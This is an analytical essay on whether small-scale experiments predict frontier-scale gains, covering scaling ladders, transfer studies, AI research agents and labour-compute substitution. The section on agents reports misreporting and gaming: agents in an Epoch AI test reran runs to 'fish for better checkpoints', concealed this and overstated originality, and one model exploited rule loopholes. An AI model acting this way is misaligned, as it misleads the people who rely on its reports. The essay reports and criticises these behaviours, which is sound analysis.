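To test an idea, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, called a ladder, once with the standard method and once with the new one. They fit a scaling law to each series and extend both curves to the compute of the planned final run. The horizontal distance between the curves at that point is the predicted compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a new method is 1.5 times worse than the standard one at 10^18 FLOP, and its gain grows as C^0.2, where C is the standard method's compute:

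f(C) = (1/1.5) × (C/10^18)^0.2

The new method breaks even when (C/10^18)^0.2 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^5 × 10^18, or about 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP the gain is 10^1.6/1.5, or about 27, so the new method could match a frontier run with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10^18 FLOP would drop it. Experiments at five scales from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP would show gains of 0.42, 0.53, 0.67, 0.84 and 1.06. The standard method does better at the first four scales and nearly as well at the fifth, but the new method's gain grows by a factor of 1.26 from each scale to the next, and extending that trend correctly predicts the result at larger scale.

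Measurement error can hide the trend because loss responds weakly to compute. With the exponent of 0.093 measured for the modern transformer, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the estimated gain by about 11%, and a 4% error changes it by about 50%. The table shows what a researcher could learn about this method from different ladders if the errors are random, the gain follows a power law, and the fit happens to centre on the true values.

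| Ladder | Typical error in each gain | 95% range for the exponent | 95% range for the gain at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rungs, 10^17 to 10^19 | 10% | 0.15 to 0.25 | 10 to 69 |
| 5 rungs, 10^17 to 10^19 | 25% | 0.08 to 0.32 | 3 to 240 |
| 5 rungs, 10^17 to 10^19 | 50% | −0.02 to 0.42 | 0.5 to 1,500 |
| 9 rungs, 10^17 to 10^21 | 50% | 0.11 to 0.29 | 6 to 110 |

With errors of 50%, results from the short ladder can't rule out that the new method makes large models worse, but results from the longer ladder can, even if the measurements are equally noisy. The longer ladder's runs take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for both methods together, or 20 hours on a hundred H100s at 40% of their top speed. A company could run about 34,000 such tests with the compute of one 10^26 FLOP training run. For an innovation like this one, x in Whitfill and Wu's formula would therefore be very large, and premise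 3 would be false.

Errors that change steadily with size do more harm than random ones. Suppose a researcher tunes both methods at 10^17 FLOP and uses the same settings for larger runs. If those settings suit the standard method at every size, but by 10^19 FLOP the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as it would if retuned, the measured gain will be 0.42 at both ends of the range. Repeating the runs would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the gain is constant.

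### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Companies can't afford to search for the best settings in their largest models, so they need rules for deriving those settings from small models. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, and a training step of the same size changes its output more. A learning rate that works well in a small model can therefore make a large one unstable. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, rescales the starting values and learning rates of each type of layer so that a step changes the outputs by about the same amount at any width. With an optimizer like AdamW, a model 16 times as wide gets a learning rate 16 times lower in its main weight matrices. Researchers can then tune a small model and use the rescaled settings in a large one. Later versions extend the rules to deeper models. Researchers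 can also find the best settings at several sizes and fit a curve to them.

Rules for adjusting hyperparameters to model size can change whether an innovation appears to work at scale. Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, but it became nearly constant once researchers adapted weight decay and learning rates to model size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models have a reputation for being unreliable mainly because they are poorly tuned. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen configurations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the scaling law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. That is far more tuning than most researchers do, but by the team's calculation, 256 runs at each of the four smallest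 sizes take about a third as much compute as training a single billion-parameter model.

They also found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They conclude that moving a well-tuned method to a larger scale is the easy part. But 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard for comparing methods. At about four characters per token, it equals a difference of 0.28 in the loss per token, and reducing the loss by that much at these sizes takes several times the compute. Large models may therefore still be hard to tune well enough for a fair comparison, even if they are easy to train adequately.

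### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The researchers fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using its partial results, and it was highly accurate.

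OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

This is strong evidence that the loss of one method can be predictable across four orders of magnitude. Choosing between two methods is harder, because a 1% error in each curve's predicted reducible loss adds up to an error of about 15% in the estimated gain, and many of the improvements that companies find are worth only about 20%.

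In 2026, Lourie, Cho and their co-workers tested one such choice, whether to normalize the numbers in a transformer after each layer (post-norm, as in the original design) or before it (pre-norm, now standard). Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle this the first time, and an influential early study had favoured post-norm for translation with plenty of data. The team trained at least 128 configurations of each design at each of three sizes, using less compute in total than five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm scaled better over the range they tested and was much easier to tune.

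The extrapolated curves alone would not have settled whether pre-norm or post-norm is better at large scale, because the result depended on an assumption about irreducible loss. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible loss, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm at sizes larger than those tested. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Estimates of irreducible loss from small models are very unstable: separate samples of 128 runs per size gave curves that agreed near the data but diverged further out. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply picking the method with the lowest extrapolated loss. They chose pre-norm partly because post-norm was so hard to tune, which is a sensible reason, but they also already knew the accepted answer.

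### Changes that failed to carry over

Alex Paino's remark that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5. According to *GPT 4.5*, a commentator's notes on a discussion among the model's developers, the team made "a number of very large de-risking runs" before the main one. One of the developers said that test loss scales predictably. This is compatible with Paino's remark, because the loss of a fixed method can follow a smooth curve even if most proposed changes to the method are worthless.

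Paino describes ideas that looked promising in small experiments but failed at scale. If 5 of 20 promising ideas work at scale, researchers need 20 large tests to find them. Those tests use much of a fixed supply of chips, but researchers still find all five. It is also unclear how carefully OpenAI had tuned its small models, or whether anyone had checked how the results changed with model size.

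Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in models with about 220 million parameters and found that many gave no improvement. This is mainly evidence that published gains depend on the details of the original code and task. Because the tests were themselves small, they can't show that results from small models fail to hold at large scale.

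In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs, with models from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design can change with size. A researcher who tests at a single size will therefore sometimes choose the wrong design, while testing at a series of increasing sizes may show one design catching up with another before it overtakes it.

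*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test. The researchers trained a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They used three repetitions of the standard model to measure how much scores vary by chance. Only two modifications were clearly better than the standard model after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and five were clearly worse.

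They then tried 12 of the changes in models with 3 billion parameters. Nine runs finished, and in each the change had an effect in the same direction as before, with seven again scoring above the standard model and two again far below it. The ranking among the seven did not carry over. The best change at 1.2 billion parameters, a modified attention formula called Softpick, fell to sixth, and a combination that had ranked seventh came first. Some reordering was to be expected, since most of the differences were close to the level of chance.

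The result is encouraging for small experiments, but it covers only a small increase in scale. The larger models trained on the same amount of text as the smaller ones and used only 2.5 times as much compute. All seven improvements were also measured against a single run of the larger standard model, so if that run happened to do badly, every change would look better than it was.

The other three runs at 3 billion parameters broke down. Two of them used changes that had already done badly in the smaller model. The third used HybridNorm, one of the two clear improvements at 1.2 billion, yet the larger model failed in all three repetitions, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Just before the failure, its gradients looked as steady as those of the standard model. Zhao and colleagues did not retune the changes for the larger size, so a lower learning rate might have prevented this failure.

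HybridNorm uses post-norm in its feed-forward networks, and researchers have known since 2020 that post-norm can become unstable in deep models. Lourie, Cho and their co-workers also found in small experiments that post-norm was unusually sensitive to its settings. Researchers could therefore have anticipated trouble from theory and a thorough small-scale search, even though a single successful run at 1.2 billion parameters showed no sign of it.

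### Choosing data from small runs

Companies also use small models to choose training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, and repeated the largest runs three times. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models used about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter ones.

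An 80% success rate means the predictions were wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs. Many of these pairs were probably near ties, where a wrong prediction matters little, because repeated runs of the same large model could differ by as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks.

The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models at one size. Unlike a ranking at one size, extrapolation can in principle predict a crossover. The curves often appeared to cross in these experiments, although the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The worked example suggests that extrapolation did not help because errors in the fitted slopes can remove as much accuracy as the slopes add.

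Changing the measure of success helped more. A benchmark normally counts whether a model prefers the right answer. Small models often don't, but the probability they give to that answer may still be informative. Using this probability, Magnusson and colleagues could correctly predict more than 80% of the pairs on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the large models' compute. The change hardly helped on two mathematics tests. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) takes this approach further, with a special measure that lets models of under 100 million parameters rank 25 text collections by how well a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on each would reason.

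The better choice about data sometimes reverses as models grow. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes over a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave a loss 0.139 lower, a large difference for a model little more than twice the size.

### From loss to performance on tasks

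Even with a perfect forecast of loss, researchers could not reliably predict what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret.

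Part of the problem is how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. If a model assigns 0.30 to the right answer and 0.31 to a wrong one, it scores zero on that question. A slightly better model may rank the right answer first and get full marks, or it may raise both probabilities and still score zero, so the probability of the right answer is not enough to predict the score.

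Loss is also a risky guide for comparing datasets, because the result can depend on the text on which researchers measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared how well models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about a passage. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

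Loss should be a safer guide when comparing designs trained on the same text. The 2026 study of pre-norm and post-norm relies on evidence that such models have equal abilities when their loss is equal, and its own models fit that rule. But Zhao and colleagues found exceptions. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on sigmoid functions raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. A change to the connections between layers raised loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points. A researcher who ranked the two by loss would have chosen the one with the lower benchmark score. The mismatch occurred mainly with changes to attention, so a scaling ladder for those changes needs to test ability as well as loss.

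### Which innovations can be extrapolated

Memory savings, such as those from multi-query attention, are the easiest to predict because they can be calculated. Exact speed-ups such as FlashAttention are nearly as easy, since a short test on the intended chips shows most of the benefit. But a short test on a few chips can't show how a method behaves in a huge cluster. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute, and its chief system architect said that hardware faults would be a main concern for the next tenfold increase.

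Researchers can also extrapolate smooth changes in loss if they tune both methods well and test them over a wide enough range of scales. Otherwise, extrapolation can fail, as it did when Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the best balance between model size and data. When gains are small, it is difficult to measure the loss precisely enough.

Abilities that appear only above a certain scale are much harder to predict from small experiments. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models do better than chance only after training with a lot of compute. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, became important for GPT-4 but would probably have been as pointless on GPT-2 as reasoning training.

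An apparent threshold is sometimes caused by the limits of the measurement. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a test with one attempt will almost always record a failure, while 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast relied on repeated attempts and included only problems that even the small models solved at least once when given enough of them. The method fails if small models never succeed or if the trend reverses at larger scale. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Similarly, some reinforcement learning methods that outperform others in short runs fall behind in longer ones.

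Innovations that prevent instability are the clearest support for premise 3. They save no compute in small models that are already stable, so they become useful only at the size where the standard method starts to fail. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would already know about the failures in their company's largest runs and could look for a remedy, but they could not easily discover one by screening ideas in small models.

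There is little evidence about good ideas that small tests reject. One candidate is attention residuals, a change to the connections between layers. The developers of the Kimi models reported benefits from it in a large mixture-of-experts model, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues it reduced performance by 6.1 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion. A researcher following that trend would have had no reason to continue. The change might help only at much larger scale, but Zhao's team tested one particular variant and did not tune it separately, and either could explain the poor result. To find out how often small tests reject valuable ideas, a company would have to try a sample of its rejected ideas in large runs, which would be expensive and would mostly confirm the rejections.

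## What AI agents have found with small experiments

AI agents now run far more small experiments than human researchers can. The improvements they find are the most direct evidence of what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, provided we know how large the experiments were, how much compute each improvement saved and whether it still helped in a larger model. Few published cases report all three.

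### Hundreds of short training runs

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model, in a set-up he called autoresearch. The model came from nanochat, the open project that trains a model to match GPT-2 for about $73. The agent edited the training script, trained the model briefly and checked its loss on text kept out of training. If the loss fell, the agent kept the change and built on it. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

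At that rate, experiments averaged about four minutes each. Even eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform less than 10^18 FLOP in that time, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. Nanochat widens its models in proportion to their depth, so the larger model had about eight times as many parameters in its layers. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup.

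Spread evenly over the 20 changes, this gain is about 0.6% each. With the scaling exponent measured for the modern transformer, saving 0.6% of the compute corresponds to lowering the reducible loss by only 0.05%, which a single pair of runs could hardly detect. Some of the changes may therefore have looked good by luck. The test on the larger model is valuable because it measured the changes afresh, but it confirms only their combined effect.

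Ten rounds like this one would give about a threefold gain, the same as older estimates of a year of software progress. But each round would have to yield as much as the first, and the easiest improvements to a given script soon run out.

The website Garry's List describes another autoresearch run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Most were modest adjustments to existing settings, such as learning rates or how many earlier tokens attention can reach. One halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, which allows more updates in a short run. Larger training runs usually work best with larger batches, so this change probably helps only at small scale.

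The website's caption on the results says that every rejected change "was correctly discarded". The experiments can't establish that, because nobody tried the rejected changes in a larger model. The same is true of the roughly 680 changes that Karpathy's agent dropped. If one of them was a crossover innovation, which wastes compute in small models and saves it in large ones, the agent's experiments would not have shown its benefit.

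Karpathy expects the leading companies to use many agents in this way, tuning small models and testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. This resembles the procedure Jeff Dean described at Google, and it can likewise miss ideas that help only larger models unless the agents also track how each idea's gain changes with model size.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data. He reported a 19% improvement in performance after 37 experiments in one night. Such a large gain from so few experiments may mainly mean that the original model was poorly tuned.

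Competitions are a harder test for AI agents because people have already searched for improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a GPT-2-sized model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as quickly as possible. By May 2025, 21 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3. The Muon optimizer had its first success in this contest, and several companies later used it in their largest models, so runs this short can lead to methods that are useful at the frontier.

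Humans made most of the discoveries behind those early records. Researchers turned the records into a test for AI agents, and agents in 2025 struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. Newer models are much better at such contests. In a similar competition for training a small image classifier, Claude Fable 5 improved on the best existing solution, though it also exploited loopholes in the rules. Speedruns also reward anything that saves time on particular chips, so a record does not require a better learning method.

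### Faster code for the same calculations

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows that a discovery from small experiments can be useful in a company's largest training runs. It needs instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system searches. Language models propose changes to programs drawn from a database, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database. The system also keeps some variety among the programs to avoid getting stuck on one approach.

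*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications. Matrix multiplication matters most here because training a language model consists largely of it. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported that this made the code for the operation 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken up only about 5% of training time.

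Testing such code takes very little computing power, since the test only has to time one operation on the intended chip. The saving almost certainly carries over to large models, which perform the same operation many more times. But, as with ZeRO, the code does not change the number of operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.

A 1% cut in training time is valuable to a company that trains very large models. On a run of 10^26 FLOP, it frees enough chip time for 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of the total compute behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. But it contributes little to software-only acceleration, since halving the training time would take about 70 such cuts.

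### Automated searches for better architectures

Some critics of autoresearch said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies had used for years to choose data, settings and model designs automatically. These methods mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that the older searches were useless by comparison, because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

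The older searches nevertheless produced the strongest evidence against premise 3 of the discovery argument, that small experiments cannot reveal innovations whose payoff grows with compute. In 2021, Google researchers ran an evolutionary search over a transformer's basic operations, using small models to score the candidates, and called the resulting design Primer. Most of its advantage came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the activation function, and adding a step inside attention that mixes information from neighbouring tokens.

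At 500 million parameters, Primer needed a quarter of the training compute of the original T5, an earlier Google transformer. At 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a standard transformer's performance with a third of the compute. The researchers also reported that its gain over the standard transformer grew with compute. An automated search in small models had therefore found the kind of innovation that, under premise 3, small experiments cannot find.

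Primer is one case, and its gains would probably be smaller against a current transformer, since improvements often overlap. It shows that small experiments can find innovations whose gains grow with scale. But Primer also helped in small models from the start, or the search would not have selected it, so it is not evidence about innovations that do harm at small scale.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. Starting from a simple design, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best possible probe. The researchers had to intervene because results on new data lagged behind the scores it was optimizing. They then ran larger searches, which revealed new compute bottlenecks.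 The probes work with a production model, but it is unclear from this result whether the same approach would find a better language model.

### Agents that had to invent a training method

Adjusting a script is easier than inventing a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the final analysis. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked them to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline.

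The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for either model to have seen it. The agents could find a different method, as long as it helped as much.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method that came close to matching SDPO. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. The figure was 15% at similar training times and without the part of the improvement that broke the spirit of the task. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

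Both agents presented their results as better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best outcomes, so that random variation looked like improvement. Their working notes show that they knew they were doing this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

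This behaviour is dishonest, and it also slows software-only acceleration. If people have to check every result, their time limits the pace of research. If other agents build on false results, they waste experiments, and a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot easily run more.

A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the agents' failure. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 4 × 10^21 operations, a hundred times the compute used for all the experiments in the transformer paper. The agents also used some of their compute on reruns that they knew could not improve their methods.

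Lack of ideas is only part of the explanation, because newer models did not fully solve the task even when they had the answer. GPT-6 Astra, which had evidently memorized details of SDPO, got the highest score with a partial copy of it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, it also fell short of the published result.

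Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO is a documented case of a good idea failing in small experiments. It probably failed because of poor execution, since human researchers had already made SDPO work on a task of the same size. Some other innovations that seem to need large experiments may also need only more careful small ones.

The test does not show how the agents would have done with ten times the compute. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, another benchmark of machine-learning research, when they had larger compute and data budgets. But *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for current research agents.

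A broader test from December 2026 also points to weak research judgement. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from across AI development, each with a budget of up to 12 H100-hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 100 means the best result possible in theory. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7, up from 24.9 for GPT-6 Astra about a month earlier. Yi and Gosai attribute many failures to agents that tested the wrong ideas, looked for shortcuts or stopped before using all their compute.

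On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2. This low score may understate progress in pretraining, the area that the payoff argument is about. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a theoretical best, which no language model can reach. Suppose a baseline has a loss of 3.3, of which 1.9 is irreducible. Closing 6.2% of the distance to zero would lower the loss to about 3.1. With the modern transformer's scaling exponent, that reduction is equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute. How much progress a score of 6.2 represents therefore depends on how each task measures success.

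Agents do better when they carry out a known process. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working on its own from a fairly vague prompt, post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. This task is closer to production work than any of the benchmarks, but it is stronger evidence that agents can do good engineering than that they can make discoveries.

### Small gains and a small sample

The table compares the cases with the clearest results. The entries for Primer use an older form of automated search, without language models.

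| Case | Experiments | Gain | Evidence from larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Timing one operation on a chip | 1% less training time | Used in training Gemini |
| Autoresearch, 2026 | Training a 12-layer model for minutes | 11% less training time | Measured in a 24-layer model |
| Primer, 2021 | Training small transformers | About fourfold at 500 million parameters | Gain grew with compute, in models of up to 1.9 billion parameters |
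| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Post-training, 3,000 GPU-hours in total | 15% of SDPO's gain | None |

The language-model agents have found mostly small improvements, with no sign that any of them grows with compute. The discovery argument predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that current agents are not yet good at research. Epoch AI's results support the simpler explanation, at least for that task, because human researchers found a much better method at the same scale. The choice of projects also affects the results, because an agent that starts from a well-tuned script and has a few minutes per run will mostly find better settings, even if other kinds of improvement exist.

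It is also too early to call these gains scale-independent, because Karpathy's test measured the saving in training time at only one model size. The changes could help a frontier model more than they helped this one, or not at all.

The public record is probably a poor sample of what agents have found. Companies have good reason to keep their best methods secret, and outside researchers can rarely afford large tests. Nobody seems to have published an example of a method that agents found in small models and that later failed at production scale. Such failures may well be common but unreported, since companies gain little by publicizing them. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviews the published work and concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing more, but that self-improvement has not yet been shown to accelerate reliably.

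A planned benchmark could provide better evidence. OpenRSI, a research project with university partners, intends to let agents work on a series of language models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with 18,432 H100-hours per attempt. If the GPUs run at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the budget in Epoch AI's test. The range of model sizes is still narrow, but the benchmark would test whether agents' improvements still work after even a modest increase in scale.

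### Faster progress at Anthropic

Agents that do poorly alone can still make human researchers much faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the results of researchers and agents working together. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

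The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index mainly covers well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work could be slower.

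METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up is a judgement. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders therefore can't check this part of the assessment, although METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

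METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This counts against a simple version of the payoff argument, in which progress speeds up only because training runs grow faster. Training compute could still have been growing, because the earlier pace METR uses for comparison already included the benefit of growing training runs.

Suppose larger training runs provided half of the earlier pace of progress and their contribution has not changed. For overall progress to double, software progress must have tripled, which is the top of the range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable. If training runs had then stopped growing, overall progress would still have accelerated to 1.5 times the earlier pace, but only if Anthropic's researchers had as much compute for experiments as they actually did.

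Experiment compute is the larger gap in the evidence. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that Anthropic sped up its research by running more or larger experiments. In Tadepalli's model, extra experiment compute accounts for 45% of the effect that METR credits to AI. AI then accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and experiment compute for 36%. He has no figures for Anthropic's chip use, so his split is as uncertain as METR's.

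Anthropic's staff have noticed the constraint. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR nevertheless expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot see what METR assumed about future chip supplies. Tadepalli explains this forecast by saying that Anthropic can add more compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips could do that only by taking compute from training or from its customers.

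## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed compute

Once AI systems can do expert research, a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

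Premise 4 of the discovery argument is that such a workforce would soon be waiting for experiments. The workforce could design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones earlier and learn more from small ones. People disagree about how much this would help when the supply of chips is fixed.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe production from two inputs with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, it is

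Y = (½K^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and H is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are fully interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = √(K × H), the Cobb-Douglas form, in which a hundredfold increase in labour alone makes research ten times as fast. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and research on fixed compute has a maximum speed however much labour is added.

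If compute stays at 1, labour rises to 1,000 and ρ is −0.2, then H^ρ is about 0.25. The average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and 0.63^(−5) is about 10. As labour grows without limit, H^ρ approaches 0 and the average approaches 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table shows the results for other values. Its second column gives the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

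| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5 | 5.6 | 6 |

The value of ρ makes little difference if research labour increases tenfold, but if it increases a millionfold, ρ determines whether research becomes six times faster or hundreds of thousands of times faster.

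The ceilings also depend on the weights. If a company spends its money efficiently, the weight on compute equals compute's share of the research budget. If that share is two thirds, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, the ceilings fall from 32 and 6 to about 8 and 3.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Critics of software-only acceleration applied the value of −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing, to AI because they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

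### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. They collected estimates of headcount, wages, compute prices and compute use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity measures the size of that response.

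The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 when compute is measured directly, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when the number of near-frontier experiments is used as the input instead. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

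A simplified example shows how the same behaviour can produce such different estimates. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and companies respond by using six times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is then about 2.58 (2^2.58 ≈ 6). Now suppose that frontier training runs became ten times larger over the same period. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before, and each researcher has enough compute for only 0.6 times as many. Because a fivefold rise in price has reduced use by only 40%, the elasticity is about 0.3.

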